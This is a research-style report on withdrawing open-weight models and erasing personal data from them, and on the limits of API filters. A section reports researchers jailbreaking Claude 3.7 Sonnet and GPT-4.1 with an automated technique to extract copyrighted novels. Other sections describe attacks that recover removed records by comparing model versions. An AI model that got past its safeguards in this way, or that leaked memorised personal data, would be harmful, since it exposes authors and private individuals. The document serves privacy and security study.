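Copies soon replaced the deleted repository on Hugging Face. Comfy Org, the group behind a program for running image models, uploaded *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* around the time of the withdrawal. A Hugging Face staff account later edited its description, so someone at the company evidently knew about that copy. In September 2025 the site still listed Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, versions converted to run on particular hardware. The user flishh still had a mirror online in August 2026.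 Its description, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, states that the mirror has no connection with Runway and that the model was trained on LAION's data.

### Banned models under new names

A copy hosted on another site can also be hard to recognise. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had already begun to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July. Most depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier shown that people used such models to make sexual images without consent.

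The new repositories had names such as "Test model", so a woman who searched Hugging Face for her own name would not find the model of her. The people who had saved the models kept a separate index matching the old names to the new locations. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions.

The reporter found the copies using a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. The list included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so a hosting site with such a list can search its storage for exact copies. But changing even one weight changes the hash. If someone rounds a withdrawn model's weights to 4 bits, this check would miss the new file, although it may still contain most of what the original had memorised.

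### Models in the dark

A derived model can be impossible to trace even if its maker isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose Llama contains someone's home address. One company trains Llama further to summarise emails, a second merges the result with another model, and a third builds a customer-service assistant on the merged version. The person whose address it is may use the assistant without learning that it came from Llama, and Meta may never learn that the assistant exists.

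Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Models in the dark*, as a name for derived models that lack the transparency or traceability needed to follow them. The name comes from a Persian expression, "army in the dark", for contributors whom nobody sees or credits. They note that companies in a chain of such models typically know nothing about participants more than one step away.

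A person can therefore send a request to delete the address to the wrong company. Meta could grant it without changing the three companies' models, and the third company could grant it without changing Llama or the other two models. The person may not know there is a reason to ask, because an assistant may still hold the address even if it doesn't give it out in a few conversations.

Graßhoff and colleagues compare three ways of distributing a model. A provider that offers it only as a service has one copy to update. A provider that has given the weights to a few selected partners can send each of them a new version, although the files are large. A provider that has published the weights has almost no chance of informing everyone who downloaded them (people have downloaded Llama more than a billion times), even though EU law requires reasonable steps to do so.

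One proposal is to give published models an update mechanism like the ones in ordinary software. This would be difficult because the files are large and there is no way to enforce updates, especially when people run the model offline. Updating the original would also not repair the models built from it. If a company had trained Meta's model further to summarise emails, replacing its weights with Meta's corrected file would erase that training, and the company would have to repeat it on the new version.

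The paper bases its argument on how supply chains work and does not count such models. As one indication of the scale, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 models on Hugging Face derived from a single IBM model, counting only those whose ancestry is visible.

Graßhoff and colleagues generalise too far when they write that every derived model creates another instance of the personal data, since further training can weaken or overwrite what a model has memorised. Elsewhere in the paper they give sounder advice, which is to find out what a model has stored by examining that model and not just its training data.

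### Tracing a model's family

In November 2025 CNIL, the French data protection authority, released GenMod, a tool that shows which models on Hugging Face came from which others. A user enters a model's name and sees its ancestors and descendants. If a training dataset contains incorrect personal data about someone, the tool is meant to help identify which models might now contain it (Berkouk and Charles, 2025, *Open source AI project*).

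CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* lists four kinds of derived model that the tool covers: models trained further, quantized models, merges and adapters (usually small sets of extra weights that people add to an existing model). In August 2026, CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced an English version and weekly updates. A search through all generations now takes about twenty seconds. It returns a list of models worth testing, since CNIL claims only that they may have retained the data.

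GenMod uses public information from Hugging Face, so it misses copies on Civitai, company servers and private disks. Even on Hugging Face, uploaders do not have to name a parent model, and nobody verifies what they enter. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 models in which only 30.2% named one. Bin Adil and Aamir write that more than 60% of models on the site document no parentage. That figure seems to come from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), where it refers to models without any description. Models trained from scratch have no parent to name, so these figures do not measure how many derived models are missing from the family tree.

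Withdrawals also make a model's descendants harder to trace. The description of alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2 lists Mixtral as the base model, because Microsoft's team started from Mixtral. Anyone searching for descendants of Microsoft's deleted repository could therefore miss the copy. In August 2026, whosouravsharma's *diffusiondb-sd15-lora*, an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, still listed Runway's deleted repository as its base. People who start from a mirror may list the mirror instead, which would scatter one model's descendants across several apparent parents.

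Information also gets lost between generations. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, started from 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed almost 134,000 descendants. They fitted this curve to the share of descendants that still showed such a restriction:

share ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

Here h is the number of steps from the original model. The curve gives about 59% after one step and 20% after three. After seven steps, public information was too incomplete or unclear to determine the restrictions on 91% of the models. The study was about licences, but a notice that a model contains withdrawn data would spread the same way, with each maker deciding whether to repeat it.

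The weights themselves are a better guide to ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, measures how similar two models' weights are at a sample of matching positions. For a model with seven billion weights, it needs to read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte download. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 public models, the tool identified all 13 known parents and made no false matches.

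The tool can also work out what went into a merge. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample y from the merged model should be close to a weighted average of the samples x₁ to xₙ from its parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

The tool finds the shares α that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. If GenMod used fingerprints like these, it could find many of the links that uploaders left out.

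Fingerprints would still miss some important cases. A developer can train a new model on an old one's answers, which may pass on information without copying any weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter the weights to defeat the comparison. The fingerprinting tool also reports a tie when a model matches two close relatives equally well, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. If a provider's corrected version, without the disputed data, differs only slightly from the original, a fingerprint might not show which of the two a derived model came from.

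### Does withdrawing a model still help?

Taking down a model's official files can be worthwhile even if determined users keep their copies, because it could reduce casual use considerably. Many people use whichever model is easiest to get, and commercial hosts may not want to offer one that its maker has withdrawn.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of altered open-weight models, found that repackaged copies remained after the originals were removed, with an average of 2.4 copies per original, but that use depended more on easy access than on the number of models available. Deleting a repository also breaks software that fetches the model from that address. In 2025, a Hugging Face user, aki0327, could not download Stable Diffusion 1.5 and asked for help in a thread on the site's forum titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user replied with the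 address of an identical copy.

The evidence on commercial hosts is weaker. OctoAI continued to offer WizardLM-2 after it was withdrawn, and Novita AI still had a page for it 18 months later. DeepInfra stopped running Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page gives "low usage" as the reason and redirects requests to a newer image generator. Hosts that dropped either model because it was withdrawn may have left no page behind, so these examples cannot show how common that was.

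Download figures do not settle the question either. The official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than six million downloads in its last month, while one later copy, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, had three downloads in the month before July 2026. But that is one of many copies, and people may have switched to better models. It would be more useful to add up downloads across all the copies before and after the withdrawal, and compare the trend with that of a similar model that stayed online. Even then, the totals would not show how many people use the model, because one automated system can download it many times.

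Two years after WizardLM-2 was withdrawn, people were still downloading alpindale's copy, with 9,808 downloads in a month. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI never withdrew, had about 300 times as many in a month. WizardLM-2's official files were online too briefly to show how popular the model would have become if it had stayed available.

Reducing casual use helps more with some harms than others. A novelist may lose little if a few hobbyists keep a model that can recite a book, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger if the partner has even one copy of a model that contains their address.

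## Does publishing a corrected version reveal what was removed?

When a provider publishes corrected weights, anyone who kept the old ones can look for text that the old version predicts well and the new one predicts badly. The passages whose probability fell most are the ones the provider most likely removed. Tiwary and colleagues measure this fall by averaging log p_old(token) − log p_new(token) over a passage, and they use the score as evidence of removal.

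Suppose a provider has removed one person's address, and someone scores three passages of ten tokens each. The people and figures are invented. Probabilities are for a typical token in the passage, and logarithms are natural.

| Passage | Old version | New version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous line from a speech | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| "Mara Lindqvist lives at 14 Alder Lane" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
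| "Tomas Reed lives at 9 Mill Road" | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Comparing the two versions draws attention to the address. The old model alone would not, because the famous line is the most probable passage in both versions. Each token of Lindqvist's sentence is about four times less probable in the new version, so the whole ten-token sentence is about a million times less probable (4¹⁰). Neither version was trained on the sentence about Reed, so its score stays near zero. Small scores are weak evidence of removal, because two training runs on the same data also produce slightly different models.

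### Classifiers and simple models

Publishing a corrected version can reveal the removed record even if the model is perfectly retrained without it, because the two versions differ by exactly that record. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, a published sum. If a company publishes its total wage bill with and without Alice's salary, anyone can subtract one from the other and get her exact salary.

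Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), using classifiers, which sort records into categories. They trained a classifier, then retrained it from scratch without one record. Their simulated attacker could query both versions and see the probability each gave to every category. The attacker had trained similar models, removed records from them, and learned how the probabilities change when a record is removed.

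The table shows how well the attacker could tell a removed record from one that was never in the data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY data | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, income data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet, photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.548 | 0.719 |
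| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

For the first two, ordinary membership inference was no better than guessing until the retrained version appeared. The digit classifier leaked almost nothing with or without the retrained version, so not every model leaks this way. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis.

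An attacker can sometimes recover the record itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. For a model retrained without one record, they derive:

C · (w_old − w_new) = a · x

Here x is the deleted record as a list of numbers, a is a single unknown number, and C is a table of how the features vary together across the training data. The change in the weights therefore gives the whole record, apart from its scale. These models usually include a feature that equals 1 in every record, which determines the scale. The attacker does not have C but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. On US survey data about income, the reconstructions were almost perfect, and the attacker did not need to guess the record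 first. The equation is exact only for linear regression. For other models the researchers used an approximation, which gave good but less accurate reconstructions.

Deleting one person's data can also expose somebody else's. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a data holder publishes the median of a set of numbers, taking the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The median of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 is 40. If the contributor of 60 withdraws it, the median becomes 30, which is another contributor's number. They also construct a task in which someone who controls a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time and using the retrained results. They designed the task to make this possible, so it does not show that language models leak this way. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing one record exposed the remaining ones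 only slightly, with scores below 0.6.

### Language models

In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) warned that honouring an erasure request could expose the erased data. They trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages about the Middle East added. They searched for continuations of "Turkey" whose probability differed most between the two versions. The second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which appears six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the retrained model alone did not find the phrase among the first 10,000 results. They added data in this test, but the same comparison works when a provider removes it.

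In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested removal from larger models. They trained Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B further on a collection of texts, then repeated the training from the same starting models with a tenth of the collection left out. Their attacker knew the first half of each removed passage, or the question for TOFU, and tried to produce the rest. The table shows the share of removed texts that the attacker completed exactly.

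| Removed text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles (MUSE) | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

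In a further test on artificial medical records, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. Comparing the versions raised exact recovery from 14% to 21%.

The new versions alone revealed very little, so they would have passed an ordinary extraction test. But much of the leak came from the old weights. With Llama 2 7B, the old version alone could complete 38.4% of the news passages, and comparing it with the corrected version added only 5.4 percentage points. Comparing versions helped less when the old model had memorised the text more thoroughly.

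Wu and colleagues call this exact unlearning, but they repeated only the final round of training. If a provider retrained a whole model on trillions of tokens, the old and new versions would differ in many small ways unrelated to the removal. The experiment does not show how well comparing them would work in that case.

The results for approximate unlearning conflict. Wu and colleagues tested six approximate methods on Phi-1.5, using the data about invented authors. Comparing the model versions raised recovery from 7% to only 7.3–9%, whereas it reached 12% after retraining. They suggest that the unlearning had damaged the new model, which distorted the comparison.

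*TRACE* (2026) found a far larger leak. Its attacker had both sets of weights but none of the removed text, and reconstructed 90% to 96% of the removed TOFU samples in full from Llama 2 7B, depending on which of six approximate removal methods was used. For two smaller models, the range was 65% to 79%. Wu and colleagues compared only the models' predictions, whereas this attack also used the weights to narrow down which words the removed text contained. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used both sets of weights and reported reconstructing removed text with more than 80% accuracy.

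An approximate removal method can leave many weights unchanged, so the weights that do change give information about the removed data. Retraining from scratch changes nearly all the weights, and the *TRACE* result may not apply to it, but few providers of large models can afford to retrain.

### What weakens the signal

Someone who can only score passages must already have candidates to test. A newspaper's rival could test the newspaper's published articles, and a stalker who suspects that a particular person requested a removal could test likely addresses. Recovering removed text without a candidate or a partial text is harder, but Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did it with small models, and *TRACE* did it with approximate unlearning.

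Comparing the versions can reveal the removed text only if that text also had a measurable effect on the old model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted five copies of a five-word phrase in the 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They scored the phrase by adding up how much each word's probability differed between the versions, for a maximum of 5. A phrase made of rare words scored 2.83, while one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23. An unusual name or address is therefore more likely to be revealed than an ordinary sentence.

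Removing several records at once helped somewhat to hide each removal in Chen and colleagues' tests on classifiers. For logistic regression, the attacker's score fell from 0.972 for a single removed record to 0.842 when the researchers removed ten of 5,000 records at once. When they also added ten new records, it fell only to 0.940. The attacker oddly did better in the second case, where more had changed, so neither figure is a good guide to how much protection a provider would get.

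Grouping did much less to protect text. The size of the forget set made little difference to how much Wu and colleagues recovered, probably because a model memorises each passage separately. Adding other data in the same update did not help much either. Wu and colleagues added unrelated text, up to ten times as much as they had removed, and recovery fell only slightly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues doubled the training data with other Reddit comments, and the score for one planted phrase stayed at 3.04.

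That score did fall to 0.26 in a different test, in which they took the model that had already learned the phrase and trained it on more public text. Such training is little help to a provider handling a removal, because the old model learned the disputed data and its weights are already public.

Adding random noise during retraining can make comparing the two versions less revealing. In Wu and colleagues' tests, enough noise reduced recovery of the removed text to roughly the level achieved with the old version alone. With that much noise, the new model was barely better on the retained text than before it had trained on any of the collection. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, ran 21 attacks and defences under the same conditions, because earlier researchers had each tested their own attack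 in settings that suited it. They found that existing defences were generally not robust.

A provider could also leave the data out of its next major model, which would have a new architecture and mostly new training data. The probabilities of many passages would then change for other reasons, so a fall in one passage's probability would be weaker evidence that it had been removed. None of these experiments tested a change this large.

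### If the old version can be switched off

Once a provider has replaced a model behind an API, nobody can query the old version. But *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that withdrawing a service does not erase the answers it has already given. Someone who saved the old model's token probabilities for a passage can compare them with the new model's. This works only if they queried the right passage before the provider replaced the model, whereas someone with the old weights can still test new passages years later.

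The provider can also limit what the API returns. When Chen and colleagues' attacker saw only the category each classifier chose, and not the probabilities, its score fell from above 0.9 to close to 0.5. They caution that an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden probabilities by submitting many slightly different inputs.

An API can reveal a removal even to someone who never saw the old version. Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the removed subject. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues used such refusals to work out whom or what a model was made to forget (*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, 2026).

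### A single erasure request

Suppose Mara Lindqvist asks a provider to erase her address from an open-weight model, and no one else has a request pending. If the provider publishes corrected weights straight away, people who download only the new version will not get the address. But hers is the only removal, so anyone who compares the two versions has only one removed item to find. If the release note mentioned a personal data request, they would also know to look for personal data.

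The provider could wait and process more requests together. New users would keep downloading her address in the meantime, and the results on language models give little reason to expect that a larger batch would hide it. If the provider never publishes a corrected version, nobody can compare it with the original, but the address stays in every copy.

The better choice depends partly on how easily people can get the address from the old model. If a simple question is enough, a corrected version reveals little that they could not already get, and it protects her from everyone who uses only the new model. If the address is hard to extract from the old model, publishing a correction could do more harm. In Wu and colleagues' test on news articles, Phi-1.5 had memorized less than the other model, and publishing a corrected version would have more than doubled what an attacker could recover from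 it.

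## How does the risk change when a model is served through an API?

If a model containing Mara Lindqvist's address were available only through an API, the provider could add an output filter within hours to keep the address out of everyone's answers, without any training. If it later retrained the model without the address, every user would get the new version with their next request.

Lindqvist could check very little of this, because a filter and a real removal could both leave her question about the address unanswered.

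### What the provider can do

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden names or phrases. A more selective one can work inside the model as it runs. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, describe a guardrail of this kind that leaves every weight unchanged. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into thousands of separate features. The researchers pick the features that respond much more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set. For each request, the software then calculates:

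ρ = (tokens that activate at least one of these features) / (all tokens in the request)

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the software sets the chosen features to a large negative value while the model answers. It does not intervene on other requests. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 5% of the retained text would exceed it.

With the guardrail, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights correctly answered 29.6% of a set of questions about biological hazards, all of which the original model had answered correctly. The figure was 50.0% with RMU, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. On general questions that the original had answered correctly, the model with the guardrail still scored above 99%. Someone running a downloaded copy could leave the guardrail out, as with an output filter, but a company serving the model through an API could keep it switched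 on.

An API provider also sees every request. Someone who wants to pull a long text out of a model usually has to ask hundreds of times, and the provider can look for that pattern and close the account. Nobody can watch what people ask a model on their own computers.

The provider can replace a model for all users at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, or withdraw it. Four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI broke privacy law when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on the case, OpenAI has retired those models and developed its current ones with new safeguards, including a tool that masks personal details such as names and phone numbers in the training data. Even if a regulator found a similar breach in Llama 3.1, Meta could not retire the model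 in this way, because other people hold copies of the weights.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not say who David Mayer was. It would begin an answer, stop partway, delete the text and show the error message "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat also ended if the name appeared anywhere in the user's message, and that the same thing happened with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

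OpenAI made two statements, according to news reports collected in the AI Incident Database. In the first, it said in general terms that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". In the second, it said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", referring to Mayer, and kept it out of ChatGPT's answers. A spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the fault.

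All of this points to a filter outside the model that deleted the answer while the model was writing it. A model that had never been trained on text about any David Mayer would have produced a guess or "I don't know", and it could still have repeated a name that the user had just typed. The fix also came about a week after the first question about the name on Reddit, far too soon for OpenAI to have retrained ChatGPT.

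OpenAI did not explain the other names. After the fix, The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* still listed David Faber, Turley and Zittrain among the names that caused the error. One theory was that OpenAI blocked people who had taken legal action against it, but according to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT could still name Mark Walters, who had sued the company for defamation in 2023.

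The episode shows how blunt a name filter can be, since ChatGPT could no longer discuss any of the many people called David Mayer. It also shows how little users can learn about a filter from outside. They could tell this one existed because it failed so visibly, but a polite refusal would have given them much less evidence.

### Complaints about false information

OpenAI had described the same all-or-nothing choice a few months earlier. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that he was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts containing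 his name, but that would block everything else about him too.

The second complaint, in March 2025, was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

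OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and the murder story stopped appearing. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the false information may still be in the system and the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to others. The group adds that Holmen cannot be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

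noyb is right that Holmen cannot check, but retraining might not help him either. The model probably invented the murders, in which case the training data contains no false record to delete. A retrained model could invent the same story or a different one. The same goes for Schrems's birthday, since a model that has never seen the right date may still guess one. Unlearning is designed for information that came from the training data. For invented information, a filter or a web search may protect the person better, although both leave the weights as they were.

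Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the first, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator handles such cases because OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. In autumn 2026, almost two and a half years after the filing, noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the first complaint as pending. The Irish regulator also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026.

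OpenAI's filters have become more precise. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes a new method that blocks specific personal details about a public figure while ChatGPT still answers other questions about them. OpenAI had told Schrems it could not do this. The company handles correction requests through web search, so that ChatGPT can use current information about the person in its answer. That helps only when the search runs and finds the right page. If ChatGPT answers without searching, it could still repeat the old mistake.

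### How much regulators could check

Unlike ordinary users, investigators with legal powers can demand documents and interview staff. Even so, the Canadian regulators relied heavily on what OpenAI told them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists the evidence: written submissions from the company's lawyers, interviews with employees, public sources, and tests that the investigators ran on ChatGPT as users between November 2023 and May 2024.

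OpenAI told the regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 not to give out private information such as home addresses, and that in an internal evaluation the two models blocked it 98% and 100% of the time. The report notes that OpenAI offered no corroboration, and finds that its definition of private information was narrower than the law's. OpenAI had no figures, for instance, on how often the models would repeat opinions or rumours about people.

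With published weights, an outside researcher could have tested the 98% figure directly by computing the probability the models assign to a sample of real addresses. That figure counts blocked answers, so it measures how well the models' training stops them from giving addresses on the prompts the company chose, not whether the weights contain the addresses.

The provider may not know what data it holds about a person either. In a smaller case from 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training, and complained to the Dutch regulator about the response. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the training data has no index by person, so the company can search it only for a specific identifier that it has verified, such as an email address. Such a search would miss other mentions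 of the same person.

A provider can change its model for everyone at once, but first it has to find out what needs to change. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on the content of their account. The Data Protection Commission closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last letter. The settlement included no change to the models already in use.

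### Extracting books through an API

The best evidence on whether memorised text can get past a hosted model's safeguards comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still under copyright in the United States, and Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised most of the thirteen heavily.

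The researchers had access only to the models' text answers, so they could not compute the probability of a passage, as people can with published weights. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached the end of the book, or they had used up a fixed number of requests. They supplied no further text from the book.

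Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a known automated technique to get past their safeguards. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

To measure the result, they looked for runs of words that appeared in both the output and the book, in the same order. They joined runs separated by only a few words and discarded every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, since short matches could be coincidence. The score is then:

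share extracted = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book

This tends to understate the amount, because it can miss text that the model produced out of order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Got past safeguards first? | Share of book extracted | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
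| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The first step failed with all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, and for a control novel published in July 2025, after the companies had trained the models. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how easily they leak.

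A model with a low score may still have memorised a lot of text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, after about 3,200 words of matching text. When Ahmed and colleagues started again from the opening of each chapter, they reached memorised text that the first method had missed. GPT-4.1 also sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier.

The providers used some of the advantages that an API offers. Google's service began to return empty answers with a link to its policy on reciting copyrighted text, but the researchers found settings and wording that mostly avoided this. Claude refused requests for long stretches of text but complied with requests for shorter ones. The providers apparently did not notice the repeated requests to continue the same book, though the Claude runs took 480 for Harry Potter and 1,000 for *The Hobbit*. The researchers often sent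 hundreds of requests in a run without meeting any safeguard.

The response was also slow. The researchers notified all four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. Although a provider could block a particular book within hours, the method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December.

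The safeguards still made extraction harder than it is with a downloaded model. Cooper and colleagues had regenerated the same novel from Llama 3.1 70B almost perfectly and could repeat the result exactly, with no filter to get around and no company able to see them do it. Famous novels are also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. A private address that appeared once or twice in the training data would usually be much harder to extract, and the attacker would not have a published text to check it against. All four companies have since released newer models, and these results do not show how well those are protected.

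### Hosted models that other people can change or run

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning that customers upload their own examples and the provider trains a private version on them. The customer never sees the weights, but the training can bring back removed information just as it does in a downloaded model. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out that this threatens unlearning even in closed models. They propose that the provider repeat the removal after each customer's training, using a change to the weights that it has calculated once:

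δ = η · G⁻¹ · g

Here g is the direction that moves the weights to make the forget set less probable, and η is the step size. G is a matrix that estimates how much each change in the weights would alter the model's answers on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of the step that would alter those answers most. The provider adds δ to the original model and can later add the same δ to a customer's version with little computation.

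McKinney and colleagues found that the stored change often still worked on the fine-tuned model, and worked better than stored changes from other methods. They do not guarantee that it will work. They say their method is meant for a company that wants to limit what its model produces, and does not cover people withdrawing their data. For Lindqvist, it would be a way to renew the suppression each time a customer's training weakened it.

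If a provider offers fine-tuning through its API, outsiders can still run one of the tests that API access otherwise rules out. A customer could fine-tune the model on some of the disputed records and see whether it then produced the others, as Deeb and Roger did with published weights. If it did, the weights had probably still contained them. If it did not, the customer would learn little, because the provider might have re-applied the removal or filtered the answers.

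A different problem is that quantization can restore text that had been removed. Serving a model at 8 or 4 bits takes less memory, which makes it cheaper, and users of an API often cannot tell which precision they are getting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the Harry Potter text stayed hidden at 16 and 8 bits but came back at 4. A company that tested a removal in full precision and then served the model at 4 bits could restore the text for every user. A company that moved from 8 bits to 4 to save money could undo a removal that had worked for months. But a company that runs its own models knows which versions are in use and can test each one, unlike a company that publishes them.

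Old versions of a model can also remain available after the provider corrects a newer one. Companies that build products on an API often ask for a fixed version so that the model's behaviour does not change without warning. Two of the four models Ahmed and colleagues tested had a date in their version names, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". If a provider puts corrected weights in its chat app but keeps an older version running for business customers, the data is still available to those customers and possibly to everyone who uses their products. OpenAI applied the measures it described to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada only to models released after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A filter could cover the old versions too, if the company applies it to them.

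An open-weight model that somebody else serves through an API may be the worst case for the person whose data is in it. The original provider cannot filter the host's answers, see the requests it receives or make it switch to a corrected version. OctoAI, for example, kept serving WizardLM-2 after its makers withdrew it. Users see only text, as with any API. If the host gives the model's real name and has not altered it, outsiders can at least download and test the public weights. The host could add a filter itself, but Lindqvist would have to find the host and ask, then do the same with every other company that runs the model.

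### Which is safer for the person whose data it is?

The table compares a model that the provider has published with one that it keeps to itself and serves through an API.

| | Published weights | Provider's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of correction | Depends on how soon the provider finishes a corrected version, and then on when people download it | Hours for a filter; much longer for retrained weights |
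| Reach | Only those who choose the corrected version; old copies stay as they were | Every user, if the provider includes older versions and customers' fine-tuned ones |
| Outside testing | Exact probabilities, internal values, relearning and rounding | Mostly text answers, sometimes hosted fine-tuning |
| Risk of extraction | Unlimited private attempts with no filter | Attempts cost money, meet safeguards and leave a record, but some succeed |
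| Careless or dishonest provider | Outsiders can show that a removal failed but cannot repair the copies | A false claim may go unnoticed, and the provider can drop a filter without telling anyone |

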